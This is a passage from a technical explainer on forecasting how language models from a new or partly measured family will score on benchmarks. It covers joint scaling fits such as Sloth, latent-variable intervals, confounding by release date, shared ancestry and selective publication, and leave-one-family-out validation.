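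Maia Polo and colleagues tested the idea on one family at a time. They fitted the relation to the smallest model of the target family and all the eligible models of other families, then predicted the performance of the target family's larger models. The errors below are in percentage points, averaged within each family and then across families.

| Relation | First leaderboard | Second leaderboard |
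|---|---|---|
| Compute curve, same slope and position for all families | 7.8 | 4.9 |
| Compute curve, same slope, position set by family | 4.9 | 3.8 |
| Size and tokens separate, position set by family, no shared skills | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| Sloth, best variant | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| Sloth without family intercepts, best variant | 7.0 | 4.5 |

These figures are from the February 2025 version of the paper. Maia Polo and colleagues published it at the NeurIPS conference later that year, and the final version describes the comparison in the same terms.

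Most of the improvement on the first leaderboard comes from giving each family its own intercept, which cuts the error from 7.8 to 4.9 points. Sloth's other refinements together remove less than one further point, and without family intercepts Sloth is barely better than the crudest compute curve. A forecaster therefore mainly needs a measurement of the target family, and a more elaborate formula does little to make up for not having one.

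Choosing the best variant makes the results look slightly better, because the best number of skills was four on the first leaderboard and two on the second. The choice doesn't matter much, since with two to four skills the errors were 4.1 to 4.3 points on the first leaderboard and 2.9 to 3.5 on the second.

The team also adapted Ruan and colleagues' capability scores to this task by predicting them from compute with a shared slope. The average error on the first leaderboard was at least 6.0 points, higher than that of the simple compute curve with a position for each family. Ruan and colleagues did not propose this use of the scores, but the result suggests that a good summary of finished models is not necessarily a good basis for forecasting new ones.

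Sloth can also be combined with the earlier method. The team fitted skills without Llama-3-70B, predicted that model's skills, and then used other models' results to convert them into a HumanEval score. The forecast was reasonably accurate for both the base and instruction-tuned versions. For AgentBench, a test of agents, the team had to drop the family intercepts to avoid overfitting. The same problem is likely to arise with the new tasks that matter most for safety, because they tend to have few results.

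### Treating efficiency as a random draw

Sloth gives a single number for each forecast, without estimating its likely error. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, keep nearly the same formulas but treat a family's efficiency as a random draw from a normal distribution. The fit estimates how strongly efficiency in one skill correlates with efficiency in another, and how widely scores scatter around the curve on each benchmark.

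To produce a 95% prediction interval, the method draws a set of shared parameters from their estimated distribution, then an efficiency for the target family that is consistent with the family's smaller models, and then a score. It repeats this many times and drops the lowest and highest 2.5% of the scores.

The theory behind the intervals relies on having many families. Cai and colleagues prove that the estimates approach the true parameters as the number of families grows, even if each family has only a few models. The standard errors shrink with the square root of that number, so halving them takes four times as many families. The proof doesn't guarantee the same improvement from testing more sizes within the same families.

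The dataset has 285 models in 170 families, an average of fewer than two models per family. Each fine-tuned version counts as a separate family, though many descend from the same few base models. The theory assumes the families are independent, so the effective number is probably much smaller than 170.

The proof also assumes that the model is correct, including the normal distribution and the shared slopes. Cai and colleagues state that the families are not a random sample from any population and that the stated uncertainty is conditional on the fitted model. An interval for a new family is therefore trustworthy only if that family's efficiency could plausibly have come from the same distribution as the others'.

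The fitted coefficients show how much that assumption matters. Because the model scales family efficiency to have a standard deviation of 1, the reciprocal of the coefficient of ln N is the increase in ln N equivalent to one standard deviation of efficiency. The last column converts this increase to a multiple of model size, at one trillion training tokens.

| Skill and defining benchmark | Coefficient of ln N | Coefficient of ln D | Size multiple worth one standard deviation of efficiency |
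|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH) | 0.432 | 0.774 | 10 |
| Instruction-following (IFEval) | 0.190 | 0.324 | 190 |
| Common sense (HellaSwag) | 0.840 | 0.384 | 3.3 |
| Logic and language (BBH) | 0.656 | 0.445 | 4.6 |

A family one standard deviation above average in mathematics therefore performs like an average family whose models are ten times larger. The figure for instruction-following is so large because that skill comes mostly from post-training. Even for common sense, where size matters most, a family two standard deviations from the average performs like an average family whose models are about eleven times larger or smaller. A forecast for a family with no measured models has to allow for this whole spread.

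Cai and colleagues didn't test that case. They made 95% intervals for the scores of models such as Qwen2-72B, Llama-3-70B and Gemma-2-9B, and each fit included smaller models of the same family. Nearly all the measured scores fell inside the intervals. This is encouraging, but apart from instruction-tuned versions, the test models came from only six families. Even if the intervals' true coverage were only 80%, six independent scores would all fall inside them about a quarter of the time.

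The intervals were especially wide for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, where scores did not rise consistently with model size. Most of the width came from scatter in the scores rather than uncertainty about the fitted parameters, so adding families would narrow the intervals only a little.

### Two fits that disagree about data

Sloth and the latent-variable framework use overlapping data and the same terms in N and D, but they reach opposite conclusions about how to spend a compute budget. Both teams calculated the allocation that would maximise each skill within the range of the data:

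| Fit | Budget (FLOPs) | Best allocation for mathematics and reasoning | Best allocation for common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sloth | 3.3 × 10²² | 31 billion parameters, 0.18 trillion tokens | 0.37 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens |
| Latent-variable framework | 1.6 × 10²² | 0.18 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 18 billion parameters, 0.15 trillion tokens |

The skills don't match exactly, since Sloth's reasoning skill also covers BBH and its common-sense skill (which the team calls knowledge) also covers grade-school science, but these differences probably don't explain a complete reversal. Cai and colleagues note that their result agrees with a separate study, which found that reasoning tasks benefit more from extra tokens and knowledge tasks from extra parameters. Neither fit is a good enough reason to train a model with 180 million parameters on 15 trillion tokens to make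 it good at mathematics.

A likely cause is that the data contain little information about the separate effect of tokens. If a developer trains every size on the same number of tokens, D does not vary within the family. Sloth's intercept then absorbs most of D's effect, which can be estimated only from families where D varies. The latent-variable framework also compares different families, but it assumes that efficiency is unrelated to N and D, which leaves it open to the selection bias that Whitfill described. Sloth avoids this bias by estimating every intercept freely, but this makes its slopes noisier.

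The disagreement matters less if the target family increases N and D in the usual proportions, because an overestimate of one effect largely offsets an underestimate of the other. It matters a great deal for a small model trained on an unusually large amount of data, or a very large model trained on little. For such a target, a forecaster should forecast with both sets of slopes and treat the gap between the two forecasts as part of the uncertainty.

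### What one target model identifies

When all the slopes come from other families, one measured model from the target family is enough to determine that family's efficiency. The forecaster needs the model's N and D and its scores on the benchmarks in the fit. For each skill, they subtract the part that the shared slopes explain and take the remainder as the family's intercept. To predict a larger model, they add the shared slopes' contribution at its N and D to that intercept. In practice, a joint fit does these steps at once.

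The anchor has to be informative. On a test with n questions, a score y has a standard error of √(y(1 − y)/n). Converting it to log-odds gives

τ = √(y(1 − y)/n) / (h·p(1 − p))

where h is the distance from floor to ceiling and p is the share of that distance that the model has covered. Near the floor, p(1 − p) is close to zero and τ becomes very large. For the invented family Q and a test with 1,000 questions, τ is 0.08 at a score of 62.5%, 0.19 at 34% and 1.05 at 26%. The middle value is small enough for a useful forecast at ten times the compute, with a one-standard-error range of 59% to 66% around the true 62.5%. The last is not.

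The results for individual families in Maia Polo and colleagues show the same problem. On the first leaderboard, giving the compute curve a separate position for each family reduced the error for 11 of the 19 test families, left one unchanged and increased it for seven:

| Family | Smallest model | Error with shared position | Error with family position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 10.5 | 2.9 |
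| Yi-1.5 | 6 billion | 11.0 | 2.3 |
| StarCoder2 | 3 billion | 13.8 | 3.2 |
| Pythia | 70 million | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| OPT | 125 million | 3.9 | 6.9 |
| GPT-Neo and GPT-J | 125 million | 2.4 | 7.8 |
| RWKV-4 | 169 million | 2.4 | 4.0 |

The last four families are the only ones in the test whose smallest model has fewer than 200 million parameters, and predictions got worse for all four. Models this small score close to chance on most of these benchmarks, and the forecaster has to extrapolate a long way from them. OPT's largest model, for example, is about 530 times the size of its smallest. Sloth reduced the error to 2 points or less for OPT, GPT-Neo and RWKV-4, probably because it combines several benchmarks to estimate each skill. Sloth's error for Pythia was still 7.4 points.

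It is therefore better to anchor on the largest target model available, and to choose benchmarks on which it scores well above guessing and well below the ceiling. If no such model exists, assuming average efficiency may be safer than using a bad anchor. That assumption worked for Pythia because Pythia is a typical family in the dataset, but a forecaster can't know beforehand whether a new developer's models will be typical too.

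The anchor should also have had the same kind of post-training as the target. Maia Polo et al. and Cai et al. both treat base and instruction-tuned models as separate families. In Sloth's fit, instruction tuning greatly improved instruction-following in every family examined but could either improve or worsen reasoning, so a base model's scores don't show how tuning changed its reasoning.

### What a second model adds

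Two target models at different scales are enough to determine the curve's position and its slope in compute, but not to check whether the relation is linear or to separate the effect of model size (N) from that of training data (D). Sloth's formula has one intercept and three slopes for each skill, so estimating all of them for one family would take at least four models with suitably varied N and D.

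Two models are enough to estimate a family's own slope, but in a second test by Maia Polo and colleagues, slopes shared across families gave much smaller errors on average. The test included the two smallest models of each target family in the fit, so the compute curve could have a separate slope and position for each family. That curve's average error on the first leaderboard was 9.4 points, compared with 4.9 for the relation with shared slopes but no shared skills, and 4.1 for the best Sloth variant. On the second leaderboard, the error with family slopes was 11.9 points, and 26.6 on the hard mathematics benchmark. The 9.4 is not directly comparable with the errors from the single-anchor test, because the two tests used different target families.

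The reason is how errors grow under extrapolation. Let z₁ and z₂ be the two scores in log-odds, and let r be the distance from the second model to the target in log compute, divided by the distance between the two models. The forecast is

z₂ + r·(z₂ − z₁)

and its standard error is √((1 + r)²τ₂² + r²τ₁²). When r = 3 and both measurements have the same error, the forecast has five times that error.

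In the invented example, suppose Q's developer has released models at 10²³ and 3.2 × 10²³ FLOPs, which score 34% and 45% on a test with 1,000 questions. The forecaster wants the score at 3.2 × 10²⁴, where the true value is 80%. If the forecaster estimates the slope from Q's two models, the one-standard-error range is 72% to 86%. If the forecaster borrows the correct slope from P and uses Q's larger model as the anchor, the range is 78% to 81%. If the borrowed slope were 2.5 instead of 2, the forecast would be 86%. Borrowing is therefore the better choice here unless the borrowed slope is wrong by about a quarter or more.

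For long extrapolations with equally noisy measurements, the forecaster should use the target's own slope only if the likely difference between families is larger than that slope's standard error. The standard error is √2·τ divided by the distance between the models in log compute, so doubling the distance halves the standard error.

The forecaster can also combine the two slopes. If slopes vary between families with a standard deviation of ω, and the target's estimate has a standard error of q, the best weight for the target's estimate is ω²/(ω² + q²), and the average slope of the source families gets the rest. In the example, q is about 0.44, so if ω were 0.3, the target's slope would get about a third of the weight. The latent-variable framework treats efficiency this way but not slopes, and Cai and colleagues name family-specific slopes as a direction for future work.

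A second model can also serve as a check. The forecaster anchors on the first model, uses the borrowed slope to predict the second, and compares the prediction with the second model's actual result. A large miss suggests the slope is wrong, but a good prediction is only weak evidence that it is right. In the example, a steepness of 2.5 would miss the second model by 0.25 in log-odds, and the standard error of the comparison is 0.22, so the check would usually fail to detect an error that moves the final forecast by six points.

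### When a borrowed slope fails

Some families do scale at a different rate. Ruan and colleagues found that Phi, which was trained partly on text generated by other models, started to benefit from step-by-step reasoning prompts at lower compute than other families, but then improved more slowly. DeepSeek-Coder, which was trained mainly on program code, showed a similar pattern. It also had the largest error of the 19 families for the best Sloth variant on the first leaderboard, at 10.2 points compared with an average of 4.1. A forecaster with an unusual target should therefore not expect average accuracy.

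A constant efficiency also requires the developer to use the same recipe at every size. If the small models learn from a larger model's outputs and the large ones don't, the small models will look efficient for their compute, and the forecast for the large ones will be too high. Ruan and colleagues note that their assumptions don't account for differences within families, and a single intercept per family doesn't either. When a developer describes such differences, the forecaster should anchor on a model that shares the target's recipe, even if that model is older.

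Maia Polo and colleagues warn of an additional risk with Sloth's learned curves, which fit well between the models in the data but are not guaranteed to fit a very different target. In their tests, a plain sigmoid gives somewhat larger errors, but its behaviour outside the data is known in advance.

### Borrowing part of a loss curve

When the forecast is of loss, a single training run can provide more than one anchor, because the developer can measure the loss at several checkpoints along the way. At a fixed size N, the loss formula becomes

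L(D) = K + B/D^β, where K = E + A/N^α

The checkpoints determine K, B and β. They can't divide K into its two parts, since N never changes. This is why Choshen and colleagues had to borrow A and α. The forecast for a larger model with N′ parameters and D′ tokens is then

L(N′, D′) = K − A·(N^(−α) − N′^(−α)) + B/D′^β

The borrowed values affect only the middle term, the reduction in loss expected from the larger size. With the corrected Chinchilla values, that reduction is 0.175 between 1 and 7 billion parameters. If it were wrong by a quarter, the forecast would change by about 0.04, or 2% of a typical loss. This helps explain why the forecast for OLMo was so accurate.

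It also suggests that the borrowed size term was not the main cause of their 37% error for OPT-175B. With the same Chinchilla values, going from 8.7 to 175 billion parameters reduces the loss by only 0.11, so even leaving out the size effect would add an error of about 5%. Most of the error probably came from the parameters fitted to OPT's own smaller models, which would explain why the error more than halved once the fit included a larger OPT model.

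## Correcting for shared ancestry, release date and selective publication

A joint fit treats each family as separate evidence about families in general, but public families match this assumption poorly. They come from a few years in which most developers changed their recipes in similar ways, many share data or weights, and developers chose which to release and document. Each of these factors can bias the fitted curve or make it look more certain than it is.

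### What release date stands in for

Newer families need much less compute than older ones to reach a given benchmark score. König and colleagues point out that training data shifted towards benchmark tasks over the same period that architectures and algorithms improved. A pooled fit can therefore attribute gains that came from the data to a new architecture.

Release date can also distort the slope in compute. Suppose a model's score in log-odds is b·c + δ·t plus a constant, where c is the logarithm of compute (base 10) and t is the release date in years. A pooled fit that leaves out t estimates

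b̂ = b + δ·Cov(c, t)/Var(c)

The fraction is how many years later, on average, models are released for each tenfold increase in compute. If b is 2, recipes improve by 0.5 a year and the fraction is 1, the pooled slope is 2.5 instead of 2. In the earlier example of the invented family Q, that error raised a forecast to 86% when the true score was 80%.

Sloth gives each family its own intercept. If each family's models came out together, the intercept absorbs the effect of release date, which removes the release-date bias from the slope. An anchor measurement from the target family can then set that family's intercept. Without one, the forecaster has to guess how far the past rise in intercepts will continue, which depends on what caused the rise.

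Adding release date to the regression doesn't fully solve the problem either. Whitfill's analysis already includes the year, and the estimated data exponent is still

β̂ = β·(1 + Cov(ln D, ε)/V)

Here ε is the hidden quality of a lab's algorithms, and V is the variance in ln D that the year does not explain. If the year predicts the size of labs' datasets almost perfectly, V is small and the same covariance biases the estimate more. A covariance of −0.2 reduces the estimate to 80% of the true exponent when V is 1, and to 50% when V is 0.4.

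Whitfill suggests either running experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, or using an instrument, which is something that changes a lab's compute without affecting the quality of its algorithms. A late delivery of chips might qualify, but only if the lab didn't use the delay to improve its algorithms.

### Giving every model the same preparation

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, tried to remove the difference in data directly. They took 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and fitted

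A = α·max(0, log C − c₀) + θ·T + r

A is accuracy, r is the score for guessing, c₀ is the log compute at which models start to beat guessing, and T is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. The coefficient θ is therefore the newer models' average lead at equal compute.

They then fine-tuned every model on the same task-related material and repeated the comparison. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics examples. The newer models' lead almost disappeared:

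| Comparison | Gap before shared fine-tuning (points) | Gap after (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, newer and older models | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K, newer and older models | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| MMLU, older models with and without added task training | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| GSM8K, older models with and without added task training | 22.3 | 0.6 |

The last two rows are a check on the method. The team trained copies of the older models on the task, which gave them a lead like that of the newer models. The team then removed this lead by giving both groups the same further training.

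Another experiment suggests that the newer models had mostly learned the multiple-choice format. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, the usual procedure takes the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant lead under this procedure. When the team rewrote the same questions in MMLU's multiple-choice style, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points. Memorised test questions are an unlikely explanation, since both formats used the same questions. Running MMLU in the continuation format shrank the newer models' lead to less than a point.

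Some families' apparent efficiency on these tests may therefore come largely from practice at the task. Qwen 1.5 seemed far better than Llama 2 and Pythia at equal compute, but all three followed similar curves after the shared fine-tuning. Fine-tuning seems unlikely to have hidden real differences by pulling every model towards the same score, because scores still rose steeply with compute afterwards.

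Fine-tuning models on the same data can also make small models more useful as anchors for a scaling fit. Fine-tuning on 64,000 examples lowered the compute at which older models began to beat guessing on MMLU from about 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs to 5.6 × 10²⁰. A straight line in log compute then explained 95% of the variation in accuracy, up from 63%.

The adjustment requires access to the weights, so outsiders can't apply it to most closed models. König and colleagues warn that it also changes what is being estimated. Forecasting the score of a released model as it stands therefore still requires knowing how much task training its developer gave it.

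In *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2025), Andy Zhang, Klyman and colleagues report that for most models, developers publish no statistics on how much of the test data was in the training data, and that outsiders cannot measure it directly. Even complete statistics would not show whether a model was trained on the task using other questions. Comparing the model's performance on two formats of the same questions is a better check for such training, if the developer gives access to token probabilities.

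A new test can also reveal inflated scores. Zhang and colleagues predicted 90 models' scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition from February 2025, using their scores on the older MATH-500. Models released after the competition did slightly better than predicted, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). All the models were newer than MATH-500, so this check can't detect training that raised scores on both tests equally.

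### Families with common ancestors

Families may also resemble each other because one descends from another or because both were trained on the same text. The leaderboard models that Zhang and colleagues analysed include 633 versions of Llama-3-8B and 288 of Mistral-7B. All versions of a base model share its pretraining compute, so comparing them shows how much post-training can change a score but not how the score changes with compute.

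Developers often don't disclose such relationships. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, infer them from what models write, with a method from population genetics. They give each model the opening of a line of mathematical text or program code, sample a continuation 32 times, and keep its first four characters. With 128 such openings, the similarity between models 1 and 2 is

S = Σ P₁(a|g)·P₂(a|g) / √(Σ P₁(a|g)² · Σ P₂(a|g)²)

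where P(a|g) is the share of samples in which a model continues opening g with a, and each sum runs over all openings and continuations. The distance is D = −log S. Two models that always give the same continuations in the same proportions have S = 1 and D = 0. If there were one opening, and one model chose between two continuations 75% to 25% while the other chose 25% to 75%, S would be 0.6 and D about 0.51.

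The team applied this method to 111 open and 45 closed models. For five descendants of Mistral-7B with known histories, it recovered the correct family tree from the mathematical openings. With program code, it got the branches right but misplaced the root. The method also placed OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models close together, although different organisations built them. All three were trained on versions of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages.

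Yax and colleagues then used the similarities to predict scores on six benchmarks. They reduced each model's similarities to 15 numbers, fitted a sigmoid to all the open families but one, and predicted the scores of the family left out. The predictions explained 48% of the variance in scores on average, with a mean correlation of 0.68. Similarity to other models therefore helps predict a new family's scores even when its recipe and compute are unknown.

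But 48% overstates how well the method would do as a forecast. The figure is consistent with an average of squared correlations, and a correlation stays the same if every prediction is too high by the same amount, such as 20 points. The method also needs outputs from the target model, so it can't forecast the performance of a model that doesn't exist yet.

Similarity can reflect shared ability as well as shared ancestry. Two unrelated models may complete a line of mathematics in the same way because both are good at mathematics. With closed models, chat services also add hidden text to the prompt, which changes the continuations. Yax and colleagues left closed models out of the benchmark predictions partly for this reason.

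Tieman and Markou (2026) separate similarity from capability more carefully in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better two models' answers compress together than separately, after correcting for length and character frequencies. They then checked how often each pair chose the same wrong answer on ten unrelated benchmarks.

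More dissimilar pairs of models shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, even after controls for capability and for similarity of meaning. The correlation was modest, averaging −0.22 (95% interval −0.31 to −0.12). Tieman and Markou also cite earlier studies in which models from different providers chose the same wrong answers more often than their error rates would predict. A forecaster therefore can't assume that two families are independent just because different companies built them.

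### What twenty related families are worth

Let k families deviate from a common curve, each with variance σ², and let every pair of deviations have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

σ²·(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k

With independent families it would be σ²/k. The effective number of families is the number of independent ones that would give the same precision:

k_eff = k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

For k = 20 families and ρ = 0.3, the effective number of independent families, k_eff, is 20/6.7, or about 3. The standard error of the average is 2.6 times what a forecaster would calculate by treating the families as independent. Adding more families of the same kind hardly helps, because k_eff is only 3.26 with 100 families and can never exceed 1/ρ, which is about 3.33 here.

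Correlation also reduces the observed variation between families. An influence that all the families share, such as the same web text, moves them together, so it doesn't show up in the differences between them. With a correlation of ρ = 0.3, the observed variance between families averages only 70% of σ².

The error of a forecast from the twenty families' average has a standard deviation of 0.86σ if the target family is as closely related to them as they are to each other, and 1.16σ if it is unrelated to them. A forecaster who ignores the correlation will calculate about 0.86σ in both cases, so a nominal 95% interval will contain an unrelated family's score only about 85% of the time. Holding out one of the twenty families would not reveal this shortfall, because the held-out family is related to the others.

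The value of 0.3 is only an illustration. One joint fit can't estimate ρ, because it can't distinguish a shift common to all families from the curve itself. Documented relationships between families provide some evidence about ρ. If families known to share data or weights fall on the same side of the curve more often than families with no known connection, their errors are correlated, and the size of the difference indicates how strongly.

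Some families are also more closely related than others. If every family has equal weight, the formula still holds with the average correlation over all pairs. For example, twenty families in five unrelated groups of four, with a correlation of 0.9 within each group, count as 20/3.7, or about 5.4, independent families.

A forecaster can give close relatives less weight. Suppose two of three families have a correlation of 0.9 and the third is unrelated. The most precise average gives the two relatives about 26% each and the third 49%, so the pair counts as little more than one family. Documented descent is a better basis for these weights than distance between outputs, which would also reduce the weight of unrelated families that are equally capable. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues calculated standard errors by treating each family as one group, and the same calculation works with groups of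 related families.

### Models that nobody publishes

Reweighting families can't account for those that are missing because of their results. König and colleagues describe the decision to publish as a collider, a variable that two others influence. They cite evidence that some labs privately test many variants and publish only the best score. Among published results, a high score is then more likely to come from a lab that had the resources for many attempts, regardless of how good its recipe is. If ten variants with a true score of 62.5% each take a 1,000-question test and their errors are independent, the best score will be about 2.4 points too high on average.

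Selective publication can also change the slope. Suppose families vary around the invented family P's curve with a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, and developers publish only models that score above 62.5%. At 10²³ FLOPs, half the models fall short, and the published ones average 0.8 above the curve. At 10²⁴, nearly all the models pass, so the published average is close to the curve. The average published score therefore rises by about 1.3 in log-odds over this tenfold increase in compute, while the true rise is 2. In the earlier example, ignoring release date made the slope too steep, so the two errors could partly cancel and make the fitted slope look plausible even though neither has been corrected.

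Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, measured this kind of bias in another field. The American company Opower worked with electricity utilities to send households reports comparing their energy use with their neighbours'. By February 2013, 111 randomised trials of these reports had covered 8.6 million households. Allcott used the first ten trials, with 508,000 households, to predict the average energy saving in the next 101.

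The predictions overstated savings by 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points of electricity use, a large error for a programme that media reports credited with savings of about 2%. Ten randomised trials had given sound estimates for their own sites, and Allcott had adjusted for recorded differences between households, but the early sites were still not representative.

Utilities in environmentalist areas were more likely to adopt the programme early, and their customers responded more strongly. Many utilities also started with households that used a lot of energy and had more to save. Investor-owned utilities tended to join later and had smaller effects. Allcott also found evidence of selection on unrecorded characteristics and concluded that even all 111 trials might not give an unbiased prediction for the whole country.

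The analogy with model families is weak. Opower's sites all received much the same treatment, whereas model families differ in almost every part of the recipe. Randomised experiments measured the treatment's effect at each site, but model scores are not experimental effects. Allcott could also measure the bias because results from the later sites came in, while outsiders may never see the scores of a model that a developer abandoned.

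The bias may also run in a different direction. Opower's early sites did better than the later ones, but the families missing from a fit on public models include the leading closed ones, whose developers may have more efficient training recipes. If they do, a forecast for such a family would be too low, which is the more dangerous error when the score measures a harmful capability. The Opower study supports the view that replications don't remove selection bias, but its figures can't be used to correct a forecast for AI models.

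The best evidence of selection would come from a register of all training runs above some size, including abandoned runs, with their scores. As a smaller step, developers could name the models and tests they will report before they see the results. Outsiders can also compare documented and undocumented families on anything observable for both, such as scores on a new test. Allcott made a similar comparison of 1,903 microfinance institutions. About 2% had taken part in randomised trials, and these differed from the rest on six of eight recorded characteristics.

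If publication depends only on recorded characteristics, a forecaster can give more weight to published families that resemble the unpublished ones. Otherwise, the forecaster has to assume a limit on how much the two groups differ. For example, if 20 of 30 families are public and the average efficiency of the other ten is within one standard deviation of the public average, the average for all 30 is within a third of a standard deviation of the public average.

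### Fitting the best score instead of the average

Zhang and colleagues avoid some of these problems by fitting their sigmoid to the 98th percentile of post-trained models' scores, so the curve marks a boundary on what developers can usually achieve with a given amount of compute. They penalise the error for a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as for one the same distance below, which pushes the curve towards the top of the scores.

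Zhang and colleagues don't use the highest score because it tends to rise with the number of models tested and can depend on one anomaly. For example, one version of Llama-3.2-1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, while the next-best version scored 36%. They mention overfitting or leaked questions as possible explanations for such cases.

Leaving out weak models shifts a boundary less than an average, but leaving out strong ones shifts it more. With normally distributed scores, leaving out the worst half raises the average by 0.80 standard deviations and the boundary by 0.27. Leaving out the best tenth lowers the average by 0.20 and the boundary by 0.87. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that if an underrepresented family consistently scores higher at equal compute, the true boundary may lie above theirs. Their boundary is therefore not a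 reliable upper limit on what a closed family can do.

To test whether the boundary holds over time, they divided the leaderboard models into four periods, the last ending in March 2025. They fitted the boundary on each of the first three periods and checked what share of the next period's models fell below it. On BBH, MMLU-Pro, GPQA and MuSR, the share was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. The boundary drifted on hard mathematics problems and, to a lesser extent, on instruction-following, where too many newer models scored above it in the earliest test.

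An error of two points is substantial because only 2% of models should exceed the boundary, so the actual share could be anything from zero to 4%. The error averaged 2.2 points across all six benchmarks, compared with 3.6 for a single fixed score that ignored compute. The test also excluded compute levels outside the range of the earlier period. Many of the later models were new versions of old base models, including at least 100 in every period based on Llama-3-8B, so the test only partly covered new families.

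In a second test, which included more new families, Zhang and colleagues evaluated about 2,400 models that were not on the leaderboard, released between April 2024 and March 2026, including Qwen3, Gemma-3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. The old boundary still lay above the best scores on most tasks. The main exceptions were again the hard mathematics problems, where the boundary rose mostly at high compute.

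The attainable score on a benchmark can be stable over time at a given compute but still change at a given model size. In a separate fit that used size and date, the attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro between the earliest and latest dates in the data, and from 3% to 94% on the hard mathematics problems. On MMLU-Pro, where the compute boundary was stable, a likely reason is that developers trained later models of that size on much more text. A forecaster who knows only the target model's parameter count would therefore need to correct for release date even on a benchmark whose compute boundary hasn't moved.

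## Running leave-one-family-out validation

Leave-one-family-out validation estimates how badly a joint fit might miss a family left out of it. The forecaster removes a family whose results are already public, refits the relation on the others, compares the prediction with the known result, and repeats this for every family. Correcting the fit for release dates and shared ancestry doesn't provide this estimate. The validation needs no new training runs, but it will underestimate the error if the fit uses any information that the forecaster would not have in a real forecast.

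### The procedure

The forecaster first writes down what the real forecast is about and what they will know about the target when they make it. The validation then has five steps:

1. Divide the models into groups, so that going from one group to another involves the same change as the real forecast.
2. Remove one group, together with any other model that would not be available in the real case.
3. Repeat the whole analysis on the remaining models, including the selection of benchmarks, the calculation of capability scores and the choice of formula.
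4. Record the predictions for the removed group and don't change them afterwards.
5. Score the predictions, put the group back and remove the next one.

For a group g with n_g models, the held-out error is

e_g = (1/n_g)·Σ |ŷᵢ − yᵢ|

where yᵢ is the measured score of model i and ŷᵢ is the prediction from the fit without group g. Averaging e_g over the groups gives every family the same weight. Averaging over models instead would let a family with ten sizes count five times as much as a family with two.

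Choosing the formula in step 3 requires a second round of validation inside the first. With 20 families and four candidate formulas, the forecaster sets one family aside, runs leave-one-family-out validation on the other 19 for each candidate, picks the best formula, and refits it on all 19. That makes 77 fits for each family set aside and 1,540 in total, which take little compute because none involves training a language model. If the forecaster instead picked the formula with the lowest error in the outer round and reported that same error, the method would look better than it is.

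To illustrate the output, we add two more invented families, R and V, whose curves differ from those of P and Q only in position. For each removed family, the forecaster averages the positions of the other three on a log scale and uses that average to predict the removed family's score at 10²⁴ FLOPs.

| Family removed | Halfway point (log₁₀ FLOPs) | Predicted score | Actual score | Error (points) |
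|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 23.0 | 84% | 91% | −7 |
| Q | 24.0 | 91% | 62.5% | +29 |
| R | 23.2 | 86% | 87% | −1 |
| V | 22.8 | 83% | 94% | −11 |

The average absolute error is 12 points, and Q alone accounts for 60% of it. The average doesn't show that the forecast is excellent for R and useless for Q.

### Choosing the groups

The right group depends on what the real forecast has to cross.

| The real forecast is for | Remove together | May stay in the fit |
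|---|---|---|
| A larger model of a family already measured | The family's larger models | Its smaller models |
| A new family from a known developer | The family, its tuned versions and its successors | The developer's earlier families |
| A family from a new developer | All of one developer's models and their descendants | Other developers' models |
| The next generation of models | Everything released after a cutoff date | Everything released before it |
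| A new type of architecture | Every model of one architecture type | Models of the other types |

Broader groups make a harder test, but there are fewer of them. A dataset with 30 families might come from 15 developers and contain only two or three types of architecture. If the data include too few groups of the kind the forecast calls for, the forecaster can use narrower groups and narrow the claim to match. *ShapleyLaw* (2026), which predicts how models perform after training on mixtures of languages, limits its claim to what it tested. Its test removed every mixture containing one language but kept a related language in the fit, such as German when English was removed. The paper claims only that the method extends to a new language when the fit includes a related one.

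Removing data points at random is usually too easy a test, because the fit can still use neighbouring results from the same model size or the same amount of data. *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026) used two stricter tests on a fit to 35 results, from five sizes of search model trained on seven amounts of data. The average error was 3.3% when leaving out one size at a time and 2.8% when leaving out one amount of data at a time. But all the models are versions of BERT, an older text model, so neither number estimates the error for another family.

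Groups at the edge of the data are also harder to predict than those in the middle. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) left out one size or one input resolution of a vision-language model at a time. Some predicted error rates were impossible (below 0 or above 1), but only when the group left out was at one end of the range. A forecaster should therefore report results for the end groups separately, particularly for the largest group if the real target is larger than every model in the data.

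### Relatives left in the fit

The easiest mistake is to remove a family but leave its instruction-tuned version in the fit. Suppose family Q in the example has a tuned version with its halfway point at 10^23.9, and the forecaster treats it as a separate family. If the forecaster simply averages positions, leaving the tuned version in reduces the error for Q from 29 points to 24. A more flexible method that matched Q to the tuned version and used its position would miss by only 4 points. The forecaster would then expect similar accuracy for a new family, even with no closely related model in the fit.

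Sloth and the latent-variable framework of Cai and colleagues both count a base family and its tuned version as two families. When Maia Polo and colleagues test Sloth on one, they also remove the other from the fit. Removing one of the 170 families in Cai and colleagues' framework at a time would often leave the base version of a tuned model in the fit. Validation folds therefore need to keep base and tuned versions together, even though the formula treats them as separate families.

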